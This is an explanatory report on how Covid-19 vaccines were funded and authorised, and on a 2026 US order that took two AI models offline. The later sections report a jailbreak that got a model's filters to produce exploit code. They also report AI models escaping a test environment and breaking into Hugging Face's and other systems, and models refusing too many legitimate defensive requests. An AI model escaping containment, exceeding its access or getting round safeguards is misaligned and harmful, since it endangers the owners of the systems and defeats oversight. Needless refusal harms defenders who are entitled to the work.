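Pfizer's first deal was an "other transaction agreement", a contract that is exempt from many federal purchasing rules and lets the two sides largely write their own terms. These agreements date from the 1958 law that created NASA. The government's guide to them is 53 pages long, while the main federal purchasing regulation runs to 1,988. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to Covid vaccines, $8.8 billion of it through such agreements. Agencies told auditors that speed was a major reason for using them, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021).

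The same freedom made the spending harder to follow, and critics call the method a "black box". Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2021) reported that three departments had committed $12.5 billion to the Covid response in this way by March 2021, and that nearly 60 per cent of it went through a single company that managed a consortium of contractors.

Hall and Packard (2022), who worked with the programme's staff, defend the contracting in *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group*. They write that the programme gave Congress and GAO unredacted contracts on request and published most of the large ones with light redactions. They also point out that no company filed a formal protest with GAO, but this is weak evidence of fairness because companies have few ways to challenge other transaction agreements.

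The programme may not have needed so many exemptions. Moderna's August order was an ordinary procurement contract with some terms adjusted for speed, and it came only a month after Pfizer's. However, the government had been working with Moderna since April, so a similar contract with an unfamiliar company might have taken longer.

### Six vaccines on three platforms

Officials chose 14 candidates from more than 100 in development and eventually backed six. They looked for promising early data, a large trial that could start between July and November 2020, and a process that could reliably make over 100 million doses by mid-2021.

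The six vaccines used three technologies, or platforms, with two vaccines on each. All six train the immune system to recognise the spike protein on the surface of the virus. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for making the protein, a viral-vector vaccine uses a harmless virus to deliver such instructions, and a protein vaccine contains the protein itself. Each company's first production order was for 100 million doses.

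| Company | Platform | First production order | Payment before authorisation? | Position in late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | July 2020, $1.95 billion | No | EUA on 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | August 2020, $1.2 billion | Yes | EUA on 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | August 2020, $1 billion | Yes | EUA on 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | October 2020, $1.2 billion | Yes | Trial results, but no request for an EUA |
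| Novavax | Protein | July 2020, $1.6 billion | Yes | Results from Britain, none yet from the US trial |
| Sanofi-GSK | Protein | July 2020, $1.8 billion | Yes | Large trial not yet started |

If the candidates succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 minus the product of their chances of failure:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the first candidate's chance of success, p₂ is the second's, and so on. If six candidates each have a 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 per cent.

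Vaccines on the same platform tend to fail together, though, so the real chance is lower. Suppose a platform has a 60 per cent chance of working against the virus, and each vaccine on a working platform has a 50 per cent chance of success. Every vaccine still has a 30 per cent chance overall. With all six on one platform, the chance of at least one success is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁶), or 59 per cent. With two on each of three platforms, each pair has a 0.6 × (1 − 0.5²) = 45 per cent chance of at least one success, and the chance that at least one pair succeeds is 1 − 0.55³, or 83 per cent.

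D'Souza and colleagues apply the same reasoning to estimates for real candidates in 2020. The four most promising each had a 29 per cent chance of success, which would give a 75 per cent chance that at least one would succeed if their outcomes were independent. But three of them used the same older method, inactivated virus, so their outcomes were linked, and allowing for this lowers the figure to 63 per cent. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine raises it to 66 per cent, even though that vaccine had only a 22 per cent chance alone. The two mRNA vaccines were the first to succeed.

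Athey and colleagues think the government should have spent over three times as much, on 27 candidates. By the twentieth candidate, each addition raises the chance of success by less than half a percentage point, but if a vaccine is worth $1 trillion, half a point is worth $5 billion. In practice, though, six companies were already struggling to find materials and trained staff, and it is hard to see how 27 could have managed.

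### The missed target

By 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the original target of 300 million. In May 2020 Slaoui had said that the programme could deliver a few hundred million by the end of that year, a forecast that BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed’s successes, limitations and lessons* (2021) called too optimistic by an order of magnitude. In late February 2021 output rose from an average of 8 million doses a week to 24 million, and the total reached 226 million on 29 March. At that rate it would have passed 300 million around 20 April, eleven weeks late.

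Part of the shortfall came from relying on vaccines that were not ready. HHS's May 2020 agreement with AstraZeneca was for at least 300 million doses, the first as early as October. That deal alone could have met the target, but AstraZeneca's vaccine still had no US authorisation in March 2021.

Production was the other problem. Few factories could do the work, and one reported waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had taken a week before the pandemic. The government gave vaccine makers' orders priority under the Defense Production Act, the law that had revived the wartime ratings system. Manufacturers generally found this helpful, but by March 2021 officials had signs of an old weakness in the system: the ratings were making it harder for producers of other medicines, including flu vaccine, to get supplies. HHS replied that worldwide demand was the main cause of the shortages.

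### How the European Union bought vaccines

The European Commission negotiated for all 27 member states and signed with Pfizer and BioNTech in November 2020, four months after the United States. It made advance payments to manufacturers from a fund of about €2.7 billion, much less than Warp Speed spent, though Germany separately gave BioNTech up to €375 million for development.

AstraZeneca delayed deliveries to the EU while it filled orders in Britain, its home country, and the EU sued. The US government had tried to guard against late deliveries by requiring companies to manufacture on a large scale inside the United States. Athey and colleagues recommend a related protection, in which governments buy factory capacity instead of a number of doses. The government then gets whatever its production line makes, whereas under a contract for doses it may have to compete with the company's other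 customers when output falls short.

Europe lost months of protection by buying more slowly, but its coverage did not end up lower. By late July 2021 the EU had overtaken the United States in the share of people with at least one dose. Poorer countries waited much longer, and many had vaccinated fewer than 5 per cent of their people by the end of that year.

### What the programme cost

Published cost figures range from $10 billion to $46 billion, mainly because they cover different dates and activities. The last column of the table compares each with the Institute for Progress's figure for the pandemic's damage, $26 billion a day.

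| Amount | What it covers | Source | Equivalent in pandemic damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost $10 billion | Money from Congress by June 2020 | HHS | 9 hours |
| $13 billion | Vaccine commitments to the end of 2020 | GAO | 12 hours |
| $18 billion | Usual estimate of the programme's spending | Athey and colleagues | 17 hours |
| At least $20 billion | Vaccine commitments to mid-March 2021 | GAO | 18 hours |
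| Over $46 billion | All contracts, including treatments and tests | Hall and Packard | 42 hours |

The $18 billion includes money taken from other health programmes, such as $6 billion from the national stockpile of medical supplies. The daily damage is also a rough estimate. Athey and colleagues assume about $33 billion a day worldwide and call that conservative. But the conclusion does not depend on precise figures, because even if the damage were a tenth of the Institute's estimate, $20 billion would equal only about eight days of it.

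A fairer test of Warp Speed is how much damage the programme itself prevented. The Institute credits it with saving 140,000 American lives and $1.8 trillion by May 2021. That estimate is probably too high, because it includes the benefits of vaccines that might have arrived anyway. Pfizer's vaccine accounted for about half the doses distributed in March 2021, and the programme had not paid to develop it. Slaoui argued that the advance order gave Pfizer a reason to take the risk, but Pfizer did not consider itself part of Warp Speed.

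### Treatments, tests and the last stage of delivery

Warp Speed was also meant to cover treatments and tests, but it achieved much less with them. Slaoui told BioCentury that researchers had run more than 400 trials of treatments, most without a control group, so nobody could draw conclusions from them. The government controlled the vaccine trials centrally and avoided this waste. The testing programme had $1.5 billion and used only push funding. It eventually helped bring more than 840 million tests to market, but D'Souza and colleagues note that home tests arrived later and in smaller numbers than in some other countries.

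The programme also planned vaccine delivery better than vaccination. It agreed about 70,000 delivery addresses with the states and sent needles and protective equipment ahead of the vaccine. But vaccinations in the first month ran at a third to a half of the planned rate. Slaoui had assumed that hospitals ordering 900 doses were ready to inject 900 people. Many hospitals were overwhelmed with Covid patients, and state officials told GAO that they often did not know how many doses would arrive or when.

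GAO asked for a national distribution plan in September 2020. Before vaccinations began, the federal government had set aside only about $340 million to help states and other local authorities prepare, compared with roughly $13 billion for the whole vaccine programme. It announced $140 million of the $340 million on 15 December, the day after the first injections.

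## How regulators authorised Covid-19 vaccines within a year

Operation Warp Speed could pay for vaccine doses, but nobody in the United States could receive one outside a trial until the FDA allowed it. The agency could either fully license a vaccine or issue an emergency use authorisation (EUA). Congress had created EUAs in 2003 and 2004, mainly to prepare for biological attacks.

### A power written for bioterrorism

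After someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress wanted a way to release unapproved treatments quickly. It first allowed this only for military emergencies. Notes in the U.S. Code's *Emergency use of medical products* show that a 2004 law extended the power to domestic and public health emergencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA's Related Authorities* (2018), the FDA can start the process only after a formal finding from outside the agency, such as one by the Secretary of Homeland Security that a domestic emergency exists or could well occur.

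For Covid-19, the health secretary made that finding on 4 February 2020 and made drugs and vaccines eligible for emergency authorisation on 27 March. The FDA could then authorise a product if the disease was serious or life-threatening, the evidence made it "reasonable to believe" that the product "may be effective", its known and potential benefits outweighed its known and potential risks, and no adequate approved alternative was available.

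The "may be effective" test for an emergency use authorisation (EUA) is much weaker than the test for a licence, which requires proof that a vaccine is safe and works, along with more manufacturing data and longer follow-up. The FDA expects a vaccine's maker to keep studying it after it receives an EUA. The FDA licensed the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 23 August 2021, more than eight months after authorising it for emergency use.

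### What the FDA asked for

The FDA demanded far more than the statute required, because millions of healthy people would take the vaccine. Its October 2020 guidance, *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*, called for at least one large, late-stage trial with clear results. The vaccine had to cut cases of Covid-19 by at least 50 per cent, and the lower end of the margin of error had to be above 30 per cent. The agency wanted well over 3,000 vaccinated people followed for at least a month after their last dose, and a median follow-up of two months across the trial. It also expected to hold a public meeting of its outside advisers before authorising any vaccine.

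The FDA chose two months of follow-up partly because side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks of vaccination. The period also gave some assurance that protection would not fade almost immediately.

A median of two months means that half the participants have been followed for at least that long. Pfizer only just met this standard, with 50.6 per cent of vaccinated people in the main safety group reaching two months by 14 November, according to the FDA's briefing for its advisers (2020). That group left out people who enrolled after 9 October. Among everyone enrolled, the share was 43.9 per cent. The FDA accepted the smaller group because it still contained 37,586 people, more than the trial originally planned to enrol.

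### Why the trial finished so quickly

Vaccine trials of this kind are event-driven, meaning that they end after a set number of participants fall ill, not on a set date. Pfizer's trial gave half its volunteers the vaccine and half a salt-water placebo, and planned its final analysis after 164 confirmed cases of Covid-19. If everyone has already had both doses, the waiting time is roughly:

T = C / (N × r × (2 − VE))

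Here C is the number of cases needed, N is the number of people in each group, r is the yearly rate of illness without the vaccine, and VE is vaccine efficacy as a fraction. In the placebo group, r was about 0.073, or 73 cases per 1,000 people a year. With 18,000 people in each group and an efficacy of 0.95, 164 cases would occur in about six weeks. If the disease were a fifth as common, reaching that number would take seven months, so the failure to control the virus helped to speed up the vaccine trial.

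The trial began its final phase on 27 July and took 100 days to reach 94 cases, then recorded another 76 in the next ten days. Cases accumulated faster partly because of the autumn wave of infections, and partly because volunteers had joined over several months and a case counted only if it began at least a week after the second dose.

Efficacy compares the rate of illness in the two groups:

VE = 1 − (rate in the vaccine group ÷ rate in the placebo group)

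The vaccine group had 8 cases in 2,214 person-years of observation (3.6 per 1,000), and the placebo group had 162 in 2,222 (72.9 per 1,000). Efficacy was therefore 1 − 3.6/72.9, or 95 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 90.3 to 97.6 per cent. If the same 170 cases had been split into about 56 in the vaccine group and 114 in the placebo group, efficacy would have been close to the FDA's minimum.

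Although the trial had about 44,000 participants, the precision of this result depended on the 170 who fell ill. Pfizer had originally planned a first analysis at just 32 cases, which was controversial among medical experts (Fortune, 2020). If 6 of those cases were in the vaccine group and 26 in the placebo group, for example, the result would suggest an efficacy of 77 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 90 per cent. After talks with the FDA, Pfizer dropped this analysis and agreed to wait for at least 62 cases, and it had 94 by the time the talks ended (Pfizer, 2020).

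### What regulators shortened and what they kept

| Step | Usual practice | Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial phases | Separate trials, one after another | One trial, expanded from early tests to the final phase |
| Test of efficacy | Large randomised trial | Kept, with about 44,000 people |
| Safety follow-up before the decision | Usually at least six months | Median of two months |
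| Manufacturing data | Arrive with the application | Due a month before the application |
| FDA review | About 12 months | 21 days |
| Advisers' public meeting | Common for new vaccines | Kept, on 10 December |
| Public comment on new FDA guidance | Usually before it takes effect | Only afterwards |

The shorter follow-up left gaps in the evidence. The FDA told its advisers that it could not assess protection beyond two months and had too little data on transmission, pregnant women or people with weak immune systems. In later results from the same trial, efficacy was about 84 per cent from four months after the second dose.

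Authorisation also made the remaining questions harder to answer, because it gave people in the placebo group a good reason to want the vaccine, and a trial loses its comparison group as they get vaccinated. The FDA said an emergency use authorisation was not in itself a reason to end the comparison. But Pfizer planned to vaccinate placebo recipients on request once they became eligible, and to offer the vaccine to the rest after six months.

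### The dispute over two months

President Trump had repeatedly suggested that a vaccine would be ready by the election on 3 November. Zimmer and Weiland (2020) reported that the FDA sent its proposed guidance to the White House on 21 September. The two-month requirement made a vaccine before the election almost impossible. On 23 September, Trump told reporters "we may or may not approve it" and suggested that the proposal was political.

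The White House argued there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the requirement, according to AP's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House*. FDA officials sent further justification, but this did not resolve the dispute. The New York Times' *White House Blocks New Coronavirus Vaccine Guidelines* traced the White House's authority over non-binding documents like the guidelines partly to an executive order of October 2019.

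On 6 October the FDA published the criteria anyway, in a larger set of documents for drugmakers. AP's *Panel details pressure campaign for unproven COVID treatment* (2022) reports that Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, then called Stephen Hahn, the FDA's commissioner, to say the guidance had approval. On Twitter, Trump accused the agency of "another political hit job".

Blocking the document might not have changed much, because the FDA judged each application separately and could have applied the same standard without publishing it. But without it, companies would have had no common public standard to meet, and the public could not have checked whether the agency had lowered its standard. Krause and Gruber (2020) argued in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that confidence in a vaccine would depend on how rigorous the criteria were. Both were senior FDA vaccine officials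 defending their own agency's policy.

The requirement for two months of safety data probably caused little delay. Pfizer had its first efficacy result on 8 November and applied on 20 November, so waiting for safety data delayed the application by at most twelve days after the result, and the company was still preparing manufacturing data during that time. An analysis at 32 cases could have given a result sooner, and the wait for safety data would then have been longer.

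### Britain and the European Union

Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, nine days before the United States. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, had been reviewing data since October, as they arrived. The agency authorised specific batches under a rule that allows the temporary supply of an unlicensed medicine during a public health threat.

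The European Medicines Agency also began a rolling review in October but used a different procedure, the conditional marketing authorisation. This is a real licence, valid for one year and renewable, which a company can get with incomplete data if it promises to supply the rest. The agency had planned to decide by 29 December but moved its meeting forward while German ministers pressed for a faster decision. It recommended the vaccine on 21 December, and the European Commission authorised it for all 27 member states that day.

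In December 2020 Britain was still applying EU medicines law, which let any member state authorise temporary supply in an emergency. Britain could therefore legally have acted as early without Brexit, which some British politicians credited for the country's lead. EU governments chose to wait for a joint decision, which gave them a stronger form of approval about three weeks later.

The FDA's extra nine days allowed more public scrutiny. Ahmed (2020) wrote that no other regulator matched the transparency of the FDA's livestreamed advisory meeting. FDA staff also searched the side-effect data themselves and found slightly more possible allergic reactions in the vaccine group (137) than in the placebo group (111). The advisers backed the vaccine by 17 votes to 4, with one abstention. Some were uneasy about including 16- and 17-year-olds, since the main safety group had only 103 people of that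 age.

### Hydroxychloroquine

The FDA had used the same emergency power much less carefully that spring. On 28 March 2020 it authorised the malaria drugs chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine for hospital patients with Covid-19, according to a letter to Hahn from Clyburn (2021), who chaired a House subcommittee on the pandemic. Trump had promoted hydroxychloroquine heavily, but the evidence was mainly laboratory work and small, poorly controlled studies.

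On 15 June, after 79 days, the FDA revoked its authorisation of hydroxychloroquine. A large randomised trial in Britain had found that the drug did not reduce deaths, and the FDA had received reports of serious heart problems. The White House trade adviser, Peter Navarro, then worked privately with a hospital on a new request for widespread access, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). The FDA did not authorise the drug again.

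Hydroxychloroquine and the vaccines had to meet the same legal test, that it was "reasonable to believe" they "may be effective". A drug that does not work can pass this test, so the quality of an emergency use authorisation depends heavily on what the agency demands beyond the statute. The agency was able to limit the damage by revoking hydroxychloroquine's authorisation, but only because researchers in another country had organised a trial large enough to settle whether the drug worked.

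### Side effects too rare for a trial

About 21,700 people received the vaccine in Pfizer's trial. If a side effect affects one person in 100,000, the chance of seeing a case in a group that size is about 20 per cent, and a single case would prove little. The FDA acknowledged this limit before authorisation, so it required doctors and nurses who gave the vaccine to report serious problems to a national database, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. It also asked Pfizer for monthly safety reports. A separate smartphone programme sent vaccinated people regular health surveys.

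Some people will by chance fall ill soon after any injection, so a report to the database does not show that the vaccine caused the illness. Researchers compare the number of reports with the number they would expect without the vaccine. They then check any suspected link against medical records.

RAPS's *Thumbs up on Pfizer COVID vax from FDA’s VRBPAC* (2020) mentions two severe allergic reactions in Britain on the first day of use, which were the first warning. The first US figures, from late December, showed 21 such reactions in 1.9 million first doses, or about 11 per million. Vaccination sites observed people for at least 15 minutes because most reactions began quickly and doctors could treat them.

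In April 2021 US officials paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six reports of blood clots among roughly 6.8 million doses. The clots stood out despite their small number because they were in veins that drain the brain and came with low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, which is an extremely rare combination. Officials lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. Earlier that month, European regulators had linked the same condition to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology.

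Heart inflammation after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines took longer to identify because it mostly affected young men, who were among the last to become eligible. The FDA added a warning in June 2021, six months after authorising the vaccines. By then, US doctors had reported about 41 cases per million second doses in males aged 12 to 29. Most patients recovered quickly.

### Speed and public trust

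In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who would definitely or probably get a Covid-19 vaccine fell from 72 per cent in May 2020 to 51 per cent in September, then rose to 60 per cent in November. Over the summer, as the share fell, politicians talked openly about a vaccine before the election. In August the White House also hurriedly announced an EUA for convalescent plasma, a treatment made from the blood of recovered patients, and "grossly" misrepresented the data, according to the Democratic-led Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis.

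The recovery followed the FDA's publication of its criteria, which Peter Marks, the head of its vaccine centre, had called "critical to building public confidence". But the first strong trial results came at about the same time, so the surveys don't show how much of the recovery was due to the clear rules and how much to the results.

Full approval is a better test of how much the emergency status mattered. In June 2021, about three in ten unvaccinated adults told KFF, a health research organisation, that a full licence would make them more likely to get vaccinated. The FDA granted Pfizer's licence that August, and the next day the Defense Department ordered troops to get vaccinated. The Republican-led House Oversight Committee's *Wenstrup Investigates FDA’s Rushed Approval of the COVID-19 Vaccine* later alleged that officials had hurried the licence to make such mandates possible. The number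 of Americans getting a first dose fell in September, which suggests that the lack of a licence had been a minor obstacle for most of those still unvaccinated.

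## The US order that took two AI models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order that took Anthropic's AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic switched both off less than five hours after the department's letter arrived. The department used an existing power, though a different one from the emergency powers regulators used in 2020 to give people new vaccines sooner.

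### The voluntary scheme of 2 June

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under the order, nothing in this scheme authorised a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

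The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model. It also warned that the scheme could miss risks if developers declined to take part or 30 days proved too short. The government had until 1 August to design the scheme, so it had no review process in place when Anthropic launched its models on 9 June.

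Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong filters against requests that could help a cyberattack. It gave Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, only to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic said that US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards before the launch.

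### From a phone call to a shutdown

On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and told him that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to make Fable do something its safeguards should have blocked. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had reason to take the warning seriously. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

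The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a source said nobody had told the company about a national security threat before then. Both accounts could be true if officials presented the jailbreak as a flaw to fix in the morning calls and as a security threat only in the 1 p.m. call.

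*The Once and Future Fable 2*, a commentary on the dispute, points out that officials waited overnight before trying to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic says he was available 75 minutes after they asked for him. The overnight wait makes a 90-minute deadline harder to justify, although officials may have needed the time to study Amazon's report.

Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 p.m. from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, telling it that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions, which would last "until further notice". The restrictions covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not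 reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by 10 p.m., according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology that could also have military uses, usually by publishing rules and lists of controlled items. An "is informed" letter is quicker because it privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security notes that those letters dealt with specific customers, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

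Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter applied to every foreign national, so even a Canadian with no ties to military intelligence needed a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain what military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

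It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would probably qualify. But an ordinary user only sends a request and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

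The Commerce Department had previously said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The vote suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

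The government could argue that access to a model gives away the technology inside it, because a rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused Chinese companies of doing this, which is called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that export rules already deal with a similar problem. Engineers can, with effort, work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but giving someone that version is not a deemed export.

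Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests the government could also argue that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, if they contain information necessary for building or using cyberattack tools. This argument would support blocking those answers, but it is a weaker basis for a letter that restricted all use of the models, unless the government could show that Anthropic's filters did not work.

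The executive order of 2 June did not prevent this, because it stated only that its own scheme created no licence requirement, and it left agencies' existing powers unchanged. Even so, within ten days of declining to require licences for AI models in general, the government imposed a licence requirement on one company.

### How dangerous was the flaw?

The government did not publish its evidence, so most of its case comes from what officials and advisers told reporters or posted online. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science advisory council, wrote that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on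 Anthropic* quotes a White House official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort."

Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the new executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The complaint is weak because participation was voluntary and agencies still had seven weeks to design the scheme.

Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a second motive, concern that a Chinese group had obtained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. The concern would explain the form of the order better than the jailbreak does, because a ban on foreign users makes sense if the worry is Chinese access. An American criminal could exploit a flaw in the safeguards as easily as a foreign one.

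Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Amazon's findings in detail. Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The company said it had deliberately set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and that the jailbreak had only gotten requests of this kind past the filters.

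These tests are good evidence that Amazon's report did not reveal any new ability to attack computers. But Anthropic ran them itself, and they do not rule out that someone could have taken the same approach further.

Few outsiders examined the evidence. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The law firm Mayer Brown was more sympathetic to the government and thought the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for a worldwide restriction on those grounds. On the public evidence, shutting down both models was out of proportion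 to what Amazon had found, though the government may have known more than it disclosed.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic complied and negotiated. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick. Amodei mostly stayed out of the talks, which helped reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

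Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable new models and a share of its computing power. These promises resemble the voluntary review in the executive order, but Anthropic made them while the government was restricting its best products. OpenAI made a similar concession without receiving a public order. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not consider this process optimal.

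### Where the time went

| Stage | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | From the launch to Amazon's call | Two days |
| Decision | From Amazon's call to Lutnick's letter | About a day |
| Implementation | From the letter to the shutdown | Under five hours |
| Outcome | Anthropic strengthened its filters by 30 June | No agreed way to measure it |

The government acted quickly partly because it skipped steps that the FDA had taken before authorising vaccines, such as publishing its criteria in advance and discussing the evidence in public. Even with those steps, the FDA reviewed the Pfizer vaccine in 21 days, compared with the 18 days that the export controls lasted.

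In June 2026 nobody had agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be before the government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. A common scale would be useful, but these companies would be writing the standard for judging their own products.

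Anthropic also could hardly rebut the government's reasons, because the letter did not state them. On the day of the shutdown, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The letter explained how to apply for a licence, which is different from appealing the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted it.

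### What users and Anthropic lost

Fable's users lost the model for nearly three weeks, although Anthropic's older models stayed available. The approved organisations lost Mythos for two weeks, and Axios reported that the shutdown had weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the problem.

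Some of the problems continued after the models returned. Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to consider whether they needed controls based on the nationality of the people using their AI tools. Some European lawmakers described the US government's power as a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI.

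Anthropic lost sales and customers' confidence, though it is hard to say how much. It was also preparing to go public, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cut its estimate of the chance of this happening by 21 May 2027 from about 88 to 78 per cent. FutureSearch assumed that Anthropic would have to disclose the order to investors as a risk, which could lengthen the regulators' review of the offering.

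### The OpenAI break-in and the unpublished framework

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

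Neither of the government's approaches in June would likely have prevented the OpenAI incident. Restrictions on foreign users do not stop a model from misbehaving in its developer's own tests, and a review shortly before release may come after those tests.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary review framework by the deadline, but it did not publish the framework. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. The tests and the threshold for covered models are classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the government applies the same standard to every company.

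The same day, five senators asked the administration for its standards, its legal authority, and the process for companies to challenge a restriction. In their letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), they supported government action against dangerous models but called for a framework in law, and warned that unpredictable shutdowns could push customers towards Chinese models. They also said that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models refused too many of its requests. Stricter filters can therefore hinder defenders as well as attackers.

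Later inquiries concentrated on OpenAI. In a letter on 2 September, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) called the company's answers insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released its logs. A week later the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of every similar incident and called for mandatory independent audits. Senator Josh Hawley also opened an investigation, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. He called it reckless that OpenAI had continued testing after noticing problems with its models' behaviour, and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. House members had meanwhile proposed laws that would let the federal government shut down AI models and would require security audits, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI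 incident*.

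## How much of the speed was prepared in advance

The Commerce Department could take two AI models offline in an afternoon because switching software off needs no new science or factories. Covid-19 vaccines needed both, though much of the science already existed in January 2020. It is hard to say how much of their speed came from that earlier work, partly because people remember only the preparation that proved useful.

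### What existed before January 2020

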